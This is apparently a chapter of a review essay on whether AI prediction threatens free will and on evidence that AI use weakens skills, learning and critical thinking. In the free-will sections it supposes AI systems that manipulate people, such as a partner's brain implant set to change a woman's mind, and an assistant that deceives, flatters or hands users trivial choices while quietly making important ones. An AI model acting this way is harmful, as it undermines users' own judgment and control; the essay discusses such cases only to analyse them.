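Schurger and colleagues fitted their model to how long people waited before moving, and the fitted model closely reproduced the early part of the readiness potential. They also tested a new prediction by interrupting people with clicks at random times and asking them to move at once. If brain activity drifts all the time, people should react fastest when it is already near the threshold. The fastest reactions did follow a slow build-up that began before the click. Because people couldn't foresee the clicks, the build-up could not have been preparation for them.

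On this interpretation, the brain commits to moving only about 150 milliseconds beforehand, close to when people say they felt the urge. That removes most of the gap that made Libet's result disturbing. Random drift may also threaten free will less than unconscious preparation would, because people asked to move at no particular time have good reason to let something arbitrary settle when they do. The model explains when people move but not which of two buttons they press, so it doesn't directly account for Soon's results. According to *Probing for intentions*, researchers still disagree about what the readiness potential reflects.

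### Why 30% accuracy means nothing on its own

AI systems may eventually predict choices much better by combining brain recordings with records of people's past behavior. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut and colleagues propose a "Turing-like test" for agency. They suggest that once an AI can predict a person's future choices with, for example, more than 30% accuracy, one could say that the AI pre-empts her agency.

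Flipping a coin would pass this test whenever there are two options, because it picks the right one half the time. Random guessing among four equally likely options is right 25% of the time, so 30% would be barely better, but with a hundred such options 30% would be remarkable. Habits also make people easier to predict. If the retired man who likes gardening spends nine Saturdays out of ten in his garden, anyone who always says "gardening" will be right 90% of the time without knowing anything else about him.

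A better measure is the share of the possible improvement over simple guessing that a prediction achieves. If guessing is right g% of the time and the prediction is right a% of the time, that share is (a − g) ÷ (100 − g). The table applies this measure to four cases, the last two of which are invented.

| Prediction | Simple guessing | Accuracy | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two buttons, from brain scans (Soon) | 50% | 60% | 20% |
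| Which of two keys, from earlier presses (Aaronson) | about 50% | 70% | about 40% |
| Whether the retired man will garden | 90% | 92% | 20% |
| Which of 100 equally popular films someone will pick | 1% | 30% | 29% |

The second row comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he recalls writing a very simple program that asked people to press G or H in any order and guessed the next key from patterns in their earlier presses. It predicted more accurately than Soon's scans, though on a different task, because people are bad at choosing randomly. Aaronson observes that everyone already knew people are somewhat predictable, since advertisers rely on it. He asks whether a prediction is better than his grandmother's would be, and how early it comes. Predicting a decision a minute ahead seems much more threatening than predicting it a tenth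 of a second ahead, when the person may already have begun to act.

A corrected test would still measure only how well an AI predicts. Even an accurate prediction pre-empts a person's choice only if someone acts on it before she chooses, for example by removing the option she would have taken.

### Whether a perfectly predictable person could be free

List thinks predictability doesn't threaten free will, because people are often predictable precisely when they act for reasons. He dislikes alcohol, so his friends know he will order a soft drink in a restaurant. He still has a choice, and his friends can predict it because they understand his reason for it. He would hardly be freer if his orders were impossible to predict.

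The friends' forecast leaves him free on all three accounts of free will. It doesn't remove his option of ordering wine, it isn't the source of his order, and he would still respond to a good reason to drink wine. The same is true when an AI predicts from someone's past messages that she will refuse to betray a friend. She may be completely reliable in this way, and most people would admire her for it.

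But an AI might predict people from the physical state of their brains, without referring to their reasons. List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. A complete physical description of a brain might allow only one next step, while a description of the same person's beliefs and aims leaves several open. List thinks the second kind of possibility is the kind that matters for free will, because beliefs and aims best explain human action. Sceptics will say that the extra possibilities appear only because the description leaves out physical details. List's answer also seems weaker if an AI could predict every choice perfectly from beliefs and aims alone, because then even that description might allow only one option.

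Aaronson disagrees about this extreme case. He doesn't think unpredictability is enough for free will, since a radioactive atom decays unpredictably without being free. But he suspects that free will requires a stronger kind of unpredictability, in which outsiders can't even work out reliable probabilities for what a person will do. If a machine could work out such probabilities for all of Alice's choices, he finds it hard to see why anyone would still say she has free will.

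Alice could defy any prediction she heard by doing the opposite, so Aaronson suggests that the machine could seal its predictions in an envelope for her to open afterwards. He thinks that if they were always right, this would change her view of herself as much as hearing them in advance. He also argues that nobody could tell a perfect predictor of Alice apart from a second copy of her, which raises the question of which one is making the choice. Mitelut and colleagues ask whether an AI that predicted a person perfectly would contain a copy of that person.

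List has the stronger argument about ordinary predictions, and Aaronson doesn't really dispute those. Aaronson worries about complete predictability, which no existing AI comes near, and he considers whether physics allows it an open scientific question. Even if Alice were completely predictable, the sealed envelopes would be unsettling but wouldn't show that her choices ignored her reasons. If free will consists in responding to reasons, she would still have it. On Aaronson's view she would not, but his view depends on whether such a machine is possible, so building one wouldn't take anything away from her.

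### Giving up a dollar because of a prediction

People who know about a prediction may act differently because of it, even if the prediction is worthless. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this in four online studies with 1,305 people, using a version of a philosophical puzzle called Newcomb's paradox. Participants could take two boxes, A and B, or only Box B. Box A always contained $1, and Box B contained either $3 or nothing. They learned that an AI had already predicted their choice and that Box B contained the $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take Box B alone. Their choice could not change the contents, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more.

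In the first study, of 200 participants, 41% of those told that an AI had predicted their choice gave up the guaranteed dollar, compared with 26% of those told that a random wheel had filled the box. The difference was larger in the second study, of 601 participants, where 42% to 45% gave up the dollar with the AI and 15% did with a random generator. Yet no AI was really predicting anyone's choice. In the first study, for example, the researchers had programmed the supposed AI to say that everyone would take only Box B.

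Giving up the dollar isn't necessarily foolish. Someone might take only Box B because they expect the AI to have predicted that choice, in which case the box contains $3. If the AI is right with probability p whichever choice a person makes, then by this reasoning they can expect 3p dollars from Box B alone and 1 + 3(1 − p) dollars from both boxes. Box B alone is better only if p is more than two thirds. But participants in the second study thought on average that the AI would be right about 62% of the time, and those who gave up the dollar weren't significantly more confident in the AI than those who didn't. By this reasoning, a person with the average belief should have taken both boxes.

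Predictions by human experts had a stronger effect than predictions by AI. In the third study, 303 people read three imaginary scenarios. In one, they had applied to two companies. The first had already decided whether to hire them, based on a prediction of whether they would also interview elsewhere, and they had to choose whether to interview with the second. Across the scenarios, people gave up the extra option, such as the second interview, in 11% of cases without a prediction, 27% when an AI had made one and 37% when a human expert had. The percentages may not carry over to real choices, but they suggest that the effect is not specific to AI. People have long deferred to experts and oracles who claimed to know what they would do.

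In the fourth study, 201 participants played five rounds and saw the AI's prediction after each. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes. Fewer of this group chose Box B alone as the rounds went on, but 31% still did so in the last round, although that choice had left them with nothing every time they made it. Across the whole study, the AI's accuracy rose from 51% to 59% because people's choices moved towards its predictions, which never changed. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures might have concluded that the AI was learning to predict the players.

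None of this took away anyone's free will on any of the three accounts. Participants could have taken both boxes, and they chose for themselves, for reasons they could explain. Naito and Shirado found no link between people's choices and whether they believed in free will. But faith in the prediction led some people to choose badly, as if only outcomes in which the AI was right were possible.

### An AI that could intervene but doesn't

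Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be responsible for what they do even if they couldn't have done otherwise. In his example, a man called Black wants Jones to do a certain thing. Black is an excellent judge of what Jones is about to decide, and will step in only if Jones is about to decide not to do it. Jones decides by himself to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones had no alternative, but he seems just as responsible as if Black had not been there.

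A sufficiently good AI could play the role of Black, the would-be manipulator in Harry Frankfurt's thought experiment. Suppose a woman's partner has secretly connected an AI to an implant in her brain and set it to change her mind if she is about to decide to leave. She thinks it over and decides to stay, so the AI never acts. If free will requires the ability to do otherwise, she seems to have lost it. If it requires being the source of the decision, she still has it, because the AI contributed nothing. Fischer and Ravizza would also say that she decided freely, because her decision actually came from her own thinking, which responded to reasons, even though the AI would have overridden that thinking if it had led her towards leaving.

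Defenders of the ability to do otherwise have two main replies. The first is that she could at least have begun to decide to leave, which would have set off the AI. Fischer considers this too slight an alternative to explain why she is responsible. Robert Kane and David Widerker give the more serious reply. To act at the right time, the AI has to rely on some earlier sign of what she will decide. If the sign guarantees her decision, something had settled it before she made it, and people who think that determinism rules out free will won't agree that she was free. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, she might still decide to leave at the last moment, so she had an alternative.

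An AI relying on predictions like Soon's would be in the second position. At 60% accuracy, it would often miss the decisions it was meant to stop and interfere with ones that needed no correction. Frankfurt's example may still work in principle, and philosophers have proposed more elaborate versions to avoid the dilemma. But it gives no reason to think that present AI systems take away people's free will just by being able to influence them. On the view of freedom that Sparrow uses, the partner would dominate her even if his AI never acted. That is a good reason to remove the implant, although her decision to stay was still her own.

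### An AI that does intervene

Derk Pereboom argues that people lack the kind of free will that would make them deserve blame. He uses four cases in which a man called Professor Plum murders someone for his own advantage. In each, Plum wants to kill, approves of wanting to, and would have held back if he had seen strong enough reasons to.

1. Neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning from moment to moment by radio and make it selfish.
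2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly, and have since left him alone.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason selfishly when he was too young to resist.
4. Plum grew up normally in a world where determinism is true, and his selfish reasoning came about in the ordinary way.

Most people think Plum isn't responsible when the neuroscientists control him by radio. Pereboom argues that no difference between one case and the next is large enough to make him responsible, so he isn't responsible in the ordinary deterministic world either. An AI could take the place of the manipulators in this argument, either by controlling someone's reasoning through an implant or as a tutor that shaped a child's values and then stopped intervening.

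Some compatibilists accept that the cases are alike but reason from the ordinary case to the manipulated one. Michael McKenna argues that ordinary people seem responsible even if determinism is true, so if no difference between the cases matters, Plum is responsible under radio control too. This position is consistent, but it is hard to believe that someone is responsible when their every thought depends on another person's transmitter.

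Other compatibilists look for a difference between the cases. Fischer and Ravizza hold that the process by which a person responds to reasons must also be the person's own. People make it their own as they grow up, by coming to see themselves as fair targets of praise and blame. When neuroscientists steer Plum by radio, they replace his process with theirs. This seems the better reply, because it explains why an implant that controls someone's thoughts is worse than a persuasive advertisement. What the reply implies about a child shaped by an AI tutor is less clear. She may come to see herself as responsible just as other children do, and all children get their first values from someone.

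Pereboom answers the objection that manipulation differs from ordinary causes because a manipulator has a purpose. He imagines that the device controlling Plum is a machine that came into existence by chance. Plum seems no more responsible for the murder than before. If that is right, an AI could undermine someone's free will without anybody intending it.

Existing assistants have far less control over people than the neuroscientists have over Plum. If an assistant deceives or flatters the woman, she is less fully the source of her decisions, but her thinking still responds to reasons. She can correct it when she learns the facts or recognizes the flattery, whereas Plum can't correct his thinking while someone else controls it.

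### Why feeling free proves little

People can't reliably tell by introspection whether something has influenced them. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* describes two theories of what makes people feel in control of their actions. In the first, the brain predicts the result of a movement and compares it with what the senses report, and a match produces the feeling of having caused the movement. In the second, people consciously compare what happened with what they intended. Both comparisons start from an intention and don't reveal how it arose. For example, a person notices at once if somebody else moves her arm, but she may not notice if somebody gave her the idea of moving it.

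Surgeons can even produce an intention directly. Soon cites studies in which electrical stimulation of certain brain areas gave patients a conscious urge to move. Mitelut and colleagues mention evidence that prompts too brief for people to notice can create a false sense of control, and that people sometimes choose an action they have more control over even when another would serve them better. An AI assistant could exploit this by offering its user many small choices with immediate results while making the important ones itself.

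Most of this evidence concerns simple actions that last a few seconds, so it doesn't show that an AI could lead someone to choose a career or a spouse without her noticing its influence. But it does mean that a user's sincere report that she decided for herself is weak evidence that she did. Still, most people who feel in control of their actions are right.

### Losing free will and losing the chance to use it

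Free will is a general capacity, which people can keep even when they use it badly or have no opportunity to use it. To take it away, an AI would have to control someone's deliberation, as the neuroscientists control Plum's, or damage her ability to weigh reasons so badly that she no longer responded to good ones. Those who think that free will requires alternatives would say that an AI could also take it away by standing ready to stop her, without fail, if she were about to choose differently. No current assistant does any of these things. Lasting damage to people's reasoning is the least far-fetched of them, since it wouldn't require an implant or perfect prediction.

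The threats people face now are mostly to the exercise of free will. False information, flattery and misplaced faith in a prediction can all lead someone to make a worse choice than she otherwise would, which can do serious harm even though she keeps her capacity to choose. Prediction can also deprive people of choices without influencing them. In Naito and Shirado's scenario, a company refuses to hire anyone whom an AI expects to interview elsewhere. If a real company did this, an applicant with her free will intact could be rejected because of something she hadn't yet decided to do. If the AI was wrong about her, the company would probably never find out.

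## Which skills and cognitive capacities AI use weakens

Cognitive offloading means handing part of a mental task to a tool. People have long done this with shopping lists and calculators, and it often does no harm, because it frees their attention for something else. But people keep most mental skills by using them. Someone who repeatedly lets an AI assistant reason for her misses that practice and may become worse at reasoning alone.

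Researchers use the word "deskilling" for several problems. An experienced doctor may lose a skill she has stopped practising, while a student who has always had an AI assistant may never learn the skill in the first place. Either may also stop trying when the assistant is gone, which looks the same on a test but might pass by the next day.

A poor score without AI doesn't prove that AI use is the cause, because the person might have scored poorly anyway. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) therefore defines the effect, λ, as how well people decide alone after a period of AI help minus how well they would have decided at the same moment if they had never had it. λ is negative if they have lost skill and positive if they have gained it. Nobody can observe the same person in both conditions, so the best evidence comes from trials that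 randomly assign who gets AI. Comparisons of the same people before and after AI arrived are weaker, and surveys in which people rate their own thinking are weaker still.

### Solving problems alone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 American adults. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, from easy ones such as 5/6 − 1/3 to ones that took three steps. One group had a chat window with GPT-5 beside the first 12 problems, while the control group worked alone. The researchers had already given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the window disappeared, and both groups did the same last three problems without help. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they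 got right.

The other two trials followed the same pattern, with fractions again and then with reading questions like those in American college entrance tests. The table gives the results for the last three problems.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (fractions) | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
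| Second (fractions) | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Third (reading) | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect because its exclusions removed the weakest participants from the control group but left most of them in the AI group. To exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, along with anyone who failed an attention check. That removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, where someone who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers.

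These exclusions could account for the whole gap in the first trial. If none of the people dropped from either group would have solved any of the last three problems, the averages for everyone who started would be about 55% for the AI group and 54% for the control group. That is the worst case, and some of the dropped people could surely have solved a problem or two, but the first trial can't establish the effect by itself.

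Liu and colleagues designed the second trial to avoid this difficulty. All 667 participants first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers dropped those who solved none. This time the exclusions were nearly equal, at 11.7% of the AI group and 12.9% of the control group. The control group also had a side panel showing worked solutions they had already seen. The researchers removed it before the last three problems, so both groups lost something from the screen. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. It was still larger than chance would easily explain, and it remained (78% against 85%) among people who had solved all three easy problems. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

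I would trust the 6 points more than the 17, though even that figure may be slightly high.

The second trial's instructions strongly encouraged the control group to use pen and paper and to take their time, but didn't tell the AI group to do so. People who already have paper in front of them will probably do better on the last three problems.

At the end of the second trial, the AI group reported how they had used the assistant. Most (61%) had mainly asked for answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% hadn't used it.

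| Group | Solved alone | Skipped | Change in problems solved since the easy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for answers | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
| Asked for hints | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
| Had AI but didn't use it | 89% | 7% | +11 points |
| Never had AI | 77% | 7% | +1 point |

People who asked for answers did worst, and people who asked for hints did about as well as the control group. But people chose what to ask for, so these results don't establish that answers are harmful and hints are safe. Those who ignored the assistant did every problem alone, just as the control group did, yet scored 12 points higher. The most likely reason is that people who turn down help are keener on fractions, or better at them, in ways that didn't show on three easy problems. Those who asked for answers may likewise have been less keen from the start.

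*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same weakness. In its logic-puzzle experiment, people asked a simulated assistant for help more often when help cost less, and those who asked did worse than those who didn't once the assistant was removed. But people chose whether to ask, so the gap may reflect differences that already existed between the two groups.

### Why fifteen minutes cannot show a lasting loss

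Much of the gap between the groups in the fraction trials could come from the control group having practiced more just beforehand. The participants were adults, who would not forget how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour. One of the last three problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, exactly repeated an earlier one, which the control group had tried to work out and many in the AI group had only copied.

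Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, and they acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. They also don't know whether it would grow with daily use or fade as people got used to switching between working with AI and working alone. Their worry that the effect could accumulate is reasonable, especially for children who are learning fractions for the first time and need them for algebra, because missed daily practice would add up over a year. But that worry is untested, and testing it would require a much longer trial.

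### Persistence

People who persist with hard problems tend to learn more in the long run, so losing persistence could eventually affect many other skills. Liu and colleagues suggest two ways AI might reduce persistence. First, if an assistant finishes tasks in seconds, people may come to expect that speed, and working alone then feels slower than it used to. That makes the assistant more attractive next time, which shifts their expectations further. Second, people who rarely struggle through a problem don't find out what they can do, so they may give up on problems they could have solved.

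Randomised trials give mixed evidence that people skip more questions after using AI. Skipping rose in the first trial, though uneven exclusions cast doubt on the comparison, and didn't rise significantly in the second. The reading trial gave the clearest result: people who had used AI skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1% in the control group. The researchers counted any answer in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts that fast. The difference remained when they removed the two lowest scorers from the AI group to make the groups equal in size.

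However, skipping questions in an online study is a fairly weak measure of persistence. Participants were paid a flat fee of a few dollars, so skipping carried no penalty, and some may have been annoyed at losing a tool they had been told to use. Someone who skips a fraction problem under those conditions may still finish a difficult course that she cares about.

### Critical thinking

Critical thinking includes checking claims, comparing arguments and noticing what is missing. An assistant that delivers a finished judgment could leave people no occasion to do these things. Most of the evidence comes from surveys. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. Gerlich (2025) found that people who used AI tools more also offloaded more of their thinking and had lower critical-thinking scores. In a survey of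 knowledge workers, those who were more confident in AI for a task reported thinking less critically about it. Chinese university students who said they were more dependent on AI rated their own critical thinking lower and their mental fatigue higher.

None of these surveys can show whether AI use weakened people's thinking or whether people who dislike hard thinking use more AI. A trial in *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the second explanation. People who said they enjoyed complex problems asked an assistant for fewer complete answers, as did people who felt confident that they could do the task alone. Thinking less critically can also be harmless. A worker who trusts a spellchecker, for example, may be right to think less about spelling.

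*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which people judged claims before, during and after talking to an AI. They were more accurate with its help, but their accuracy before each session didn't detectably improve over the weeks, and their accuracy on new claims just after using it fell. The study is more informative than a survey because it measured what people could do. But it had no comparison group without AI, so boredom or harder claims could also explain the fall.

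The reading trial by Liu and colleagues comes closest here to randomised evidence. Participants were asked how the writer of one text would respond to the argument in another, a modest form of critical thinking, and the AI group scored 13 points lower. The trial has the same limits as the fraction trials, and its analysis included only 168 people.

### Memory

People remember what they have worked on, and they have less reason to hold sentences in mind when an assistant composes them. Jolakoski and colleagues describe an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues in which 54 adults wrote essays in three 20-minute sessions over four months. Those who wrote with a language model were worse at quoting from their own essays immediately afterwards, and scalp recordings taken while they wrote showed weaker links between activity in different brain areas.

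The result is fairly ordinary, because it is hard to quote a sentence that somebody else wrote, though news stories about brain activity can make it sound alarming. Weaker brain connections during an easier task don't mean that the brain has changed, and Jolakoski and colleagues say that the experiment doesn't establish permanent damage. Only 18 people came back for a further session in which they swapped conditions.

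Liu and colleagues report that in a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025), undergraduates who had done coursework with AI showed lasting drops in performance. This is evidence that they learned less of the material, not that their ability to remember declined. Offloading can also help memory. Maier and colleagues cite research in which people remembered new material better after storing other information externally.

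### What doctors notice without AI

The most discussed evidence from real work concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor who gets used to these marks might search less actively, and so miss more adenomas when working without them.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI, comparing those done before their clinics introduced AI with those done after. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these procedures before and 22.4% after. That is a fall of six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate, not 6% as some accounts say. If the doctors really lost that much skill, some patients' health would suffer.

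Critics have given several reasons to doubt that the doctors became worse at spotting growths. The patients seen before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. Budzyń and colleagues didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do much of the looking. The study covered only 19 doctors. The number of adenomas found per procedure and the detection of advanced growths didn't fall significantly, although one would expect both to fall if the doctors' skills had declined. An earlier randomised trial also found that this kind of AI didn't improve detection, which makes it less clear why doctors would have come to depend on it.

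These objections don't refute the finding, which remains the best available sign that experienced professionals can lose a perceptual skill. A drop of a fifth is large enough to justify a better study. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* concludes that the case for skill loss at work rests on this contested study, the precedent of aviation, and small or correlational findings, while research on earlier technologies largely points against it.

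### Learning new skills

It is easier to show that AI use hinders learning than that it erodes an existing skill, because the effect can appear within a few weeks. Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey, who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a tutor version that gave hints and worked through problems in steps, or without AI. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives the gains during practice as 48% for the chatbot and 127% for the tutor. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the chatbot scored 17% below those who had practised without AI, according to Jolakoski and colleagues. Students who had used the tutor did not do significantly worse than those who had practised without AI.

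This trial is the strongest single piece of evidence that careless use of AI can harm learning, because it combined random assignment, a real school subject and a later exam. Maier and colleagues point out that the students who did worse didn't realise it, which makes learners less likely to correct the problem themselves. However, the trial measured what students failed to learn, so it doesn't show that they lost anything they already knew.

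Adults may also learn less of a technical skill when they use AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave AI access to a randomly chosen group of programmers working with an unfamiliar code library, a collection of ready-made functions. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* reports that those with AI had mastered less of the library afterwards, and that the effect seemed to depend on how they had used the assistant. The sample was small. A meta-analysis of coding studies that Maier and colleagues cite found that AI made people more productive while they used it but had no significant effect on what they learned.

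Maier and colleagues tested whether discouraging people from asking for answers helps them learn more. In August 2026, they gave 704 British adults ten fraction problems for practice, then a six-problem test without help. Their AI assistant explained how to approach a problem by default and gave the full answer only on request. People given only this assistant solved 62% of the test problems, and people with no AI solved 65%, a difference that could easily be chance. Fewer than 40% of the assistant-only group ever asked for a full answer, whereas 61% of people in Liu's second trial mainly asked for answers. Having to ask for the full answer may have protected the group's learning. But the range of uncertainty includes a loss as large as the one Liu and colleagues found, so the two results don't contradict each other.

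Some participants also received feedback after each problem, which told them how they had used the assistant, what this meant for their practice and what to watch for next. They asked for full answers on about one problem in nine, compared with one in six for people without feedback, and solved about 66% of the test, compared with 60%. The feedback worked mostly by breaking the habit of asking for one answer after another. After asking for an answer, people with feedback asked for the next one 56% of the time, while people without it did so 70% of the time. Maier and colleagues also tried awarding points for using less help. People then consulted the assistant less but did no better on the test, perhaps because they gave up useful explanations along with the answers.

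The results for feedback are promising but uncertain, since the range of plausible effects just includes zero. People who got feedback ended up doing about as well as those who had never had AI, so the feedback may have prevented a loss, but using the assistant gave them no advantage.

### When people gain from AI

Some people perform better without AI after having used it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which participants did a follow-up task without AI. Prior use of AI harmed neither more educated nor less educated people. Less educated people who had used AI did modestly better than similar people who had not, though they still trailed the more educated group. As in Liu's trials, the follow-up came too soon to show a durable change in skill, so favourable results also call for caution.

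Teaching tools have had clearer successes. Maier and colleagues cite a study in which an AI tutor that followed good teaching practice outperformed active classroom lessons, and another in which AI-written mathematics hints helped students about as much as hints from human tutors.

Professional Go players are an encouraging example outside the classroom. Shin and colleagues (2023) used a Go program to evaluate professional moves over several decades and found that players made better decisions and tried more new moves after programs had surpassed them. Players study with the programs but compete without them, so they have a strong reason to learn why a move is good. Some of the improvement may come from memorising openings, and the study compared play over time rather than randomly assigning players to use the programs. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people inevitably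 get worse at tasks that machines do better.

### A model of long-term decline

No experiment has followed people's general abilities through many years of AI use, so Jolakoski and colleagues built a mathematical model of what could happen. It has three variables. X is fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Y is crystallised knowledge, meaning what a person has learned. Z is the ability of AI. In simplified notation, X and Y change over time as follows:

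dX/dt = m₁ + (b₁ + w₁H)X + (c₁ + w₂H)Y

dY/dt = m₂ + (b₂ + w₃H)Y + (c₂ + w₄H)X

The m terms are constant inputs. The b terms are negative and make each ability fade. The c terms represent how knowledge helps people reason and how reasoning helps them gain knowledge. Without AI, H is zero, and the two abilities settle at about 88 and 105 on a scale where 100 is average. Each w is the largest change that AI can make to the term beside it, for better or worse.

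H is the fraction of that change that has taken effect. It depends on R, the ability of AI divided by a combined measure of human ability:

H = R⁴ / (1 + R⁴)

Because of the fourth power, AI has little effect while it is well behind people and a large effect once it passes them. H is only 0.08 when R is 0.54, the value the researchers derived from a benchmark of AI models. It reaches 0.5 when AI and people are equally able, and 0.94 when AI is twice as able. In a third equation, Z grows quickly towards a ceiling, K + k₁X + k₂Y, which is higher when people know more and reason better. K is the part of the ceiling that doesn't depend on people.

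Suppose AI makes reasoning fade faster but also helps people turn reasoning into knowledge. Call the first effect n and the second p, each measured as a share of the normal rate. The outcome depends on which is larger:

- If p is less than n, both reasoning and knowledge decline.
- If p is between n and 1.89n, knowledge rises but reasoning declines.
- If p is more than 1.89n, both rise.

The value 1.89 is b₁b₂ / (c₁c₂), so it depends on how fast the abilities fade and how strongly they support each other. When n is 0.5, for example, a p of 0.25 lowers reasoning by 5.8 points and knowledge by 4.1. Raising p to 1.2 increases reasoning by 2.3 points and knowledge by 12.2.

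The model also has a tipping point. If AI weakens reasoning's contribution to knowledge, knowledge falls and then supports reasoning less. H also grows as people's abilities fall relative to AI, which strengthens the effect. Up to the tipping point, both abilities settle at a lower level, but beyond it they can't settle at any positive level of knowledge. When w₄ is −1.5 times c₂, the tipping point is at a K of about 12. Shortly before that, people's abilities would recover more and more slowly from any disturbance, which could in theory serve as a warning.

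However, tipping requires a very strong effect. It first becomes possible when w₄ is −1.23 times c₂. At full strength, AI would then more than cancel the contribution of reasoning to knowledge, so people who reasoned better would end up knowing less. If AI weakens only the support that knowledge gives to reasoning, the change has to be more than twice as large, at −2.6 times c₁. With other settings, the two abilities rise and fall in a cycle of about 31 years, with reasoning swinging between 9 and 43, which seems unlikely to describe anyone.

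Jolakoski and colleagues chose the sizes of AI's effects to explore them, rather than estimating them from data. They also assumed how people's abilities change between the ages of 20 and 60, put human and machine ability on one scale, and left out all differences between individuals. The model therefore can't be used to estimate how likely decline is, but it gives a reason to measure whether people who use AI still reason while they learn. The trials of answers and hints are a small start on this.

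### What two international panels concluded

The International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues judged in early 2026 that AI can affect people's autonomy through their cognitive skills, beliefs and decisions, and that the effects differ between people and uses. It said that relying on AI may harm critical thinking in some contexts, but that research on this is at an early stage. Its main examples of weakened skills were the colonoscopy study and a survey of 666 people, neither of which was randomised. It also stressed that nobody has the long-term evidence to tell whether people are temporarily adjusting to a new tool or changing lastingly, and it considered it highly speculative that weakened autonomy could cause wider social harm.

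A scientific panel reached a similar view in a report the United Nations (2026) released on 1 July. The panel described the evidence on autonomy as "still emerging" and said that existing studies capture snapshots and don't show how effects build up over time. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Bengio also co-chairs the panel and its report cites the earlier one. But both judgments fit the trials. There is good evidence that some uses of AI reduce what people learn or how well they perform immediately afterwards, but very little evidence about effects over years.

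One reason for the gap may be that AI researchers have paid little attention to deskilling. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on the subject. They partly blame commercial incentives, since a company earns little from encouraging people to use its product less. But their search missed much relevant work because researchers in education and medicine publish elsewhere.

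### Whether lost skills come back

People who lose a skill through disuse may regain it through practice. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, calls this the most straightforward kind of skill loss to fix, because teachers can restore the practice that AI displaced. It is also the easiest kind to notice, because the person used to do better. A trainee who never learned to read a scan has no earlier performance to compare with, and she needs to be taught the skill for the first time.

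Recovery is possible even in the model by Jolakoski and colleagues. If people stopped using AI altogether, H would return to zero and their abilities would slowly return to their starting level, however far they had fallen. Roughly two thirds of the remaining gap would close every 20 years. But the researchers chose that speed when they set up the model, so it is not evidence of how long a doctor would need to recover.

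*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a study that could test whether people lose checking skills when they use AI. An organisation would introduce an AI checking tool to its teams in random order, so some teams would have used it longer than others. Researchers would regularly take the tool away and test everyone on comparable cases, to separate lost skill from changes in the work itself. They could also randomly assign some teams extra practice to see whether it prevents a decline. Nobody has yet measured how long professionals keep a skill after AI takes over the task, or how long they need to get it back.

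## When losing a skill means losing agency

Sailors once found their position by measuring the height of the sun and stars above the horizon. Most now rely on GPS, and few could navigate without it. Sharma and colleagues use this example to distinguish deskilling from disempowerment. These sailors have lost a skill, but they know their position more accurately than earlier sailors did and can still sail where they want. On this account, losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values.

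Joshua Krook, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, is much more pessimistic. In *When Autonomy Breaks* he argues that people will gradually lose the ability to think critically, make decisions and care for one another, and that this is an existential risk even if AI acts entirely in humanity's interests. Sharma and colleagues' exception would cover most of these skills, since nobody can see the world accurately without some critical thinking. The two positions are therefore compatible in principle. But it is doubtful whether AI would cause people to lose these skills, and whether the loss would be as grave and permanent as Krook thinks.

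### From "AI does it better" to "people can no longer do it"

Krook assumes that AI will outperform people at many tasks, and that people will therefore hand over decisions until deciding for themselves only makes their lives worse. He assumes that institutions will then prefer AI's decisions and resist human ones, and that nothing could make up for the loss of autonomy.

His assumption about AI's abilities has held up. In early 2025 he cited GPT-4's score of 90% on the American medical licensing exam, and AI has since solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics. But software can check a proof, whereas a decision about whom to marry can only be judged by what someone wants from a marriage. An AI might predict very accurately which couples will stay together, but somebody still has to decide whether staying together is what matters.

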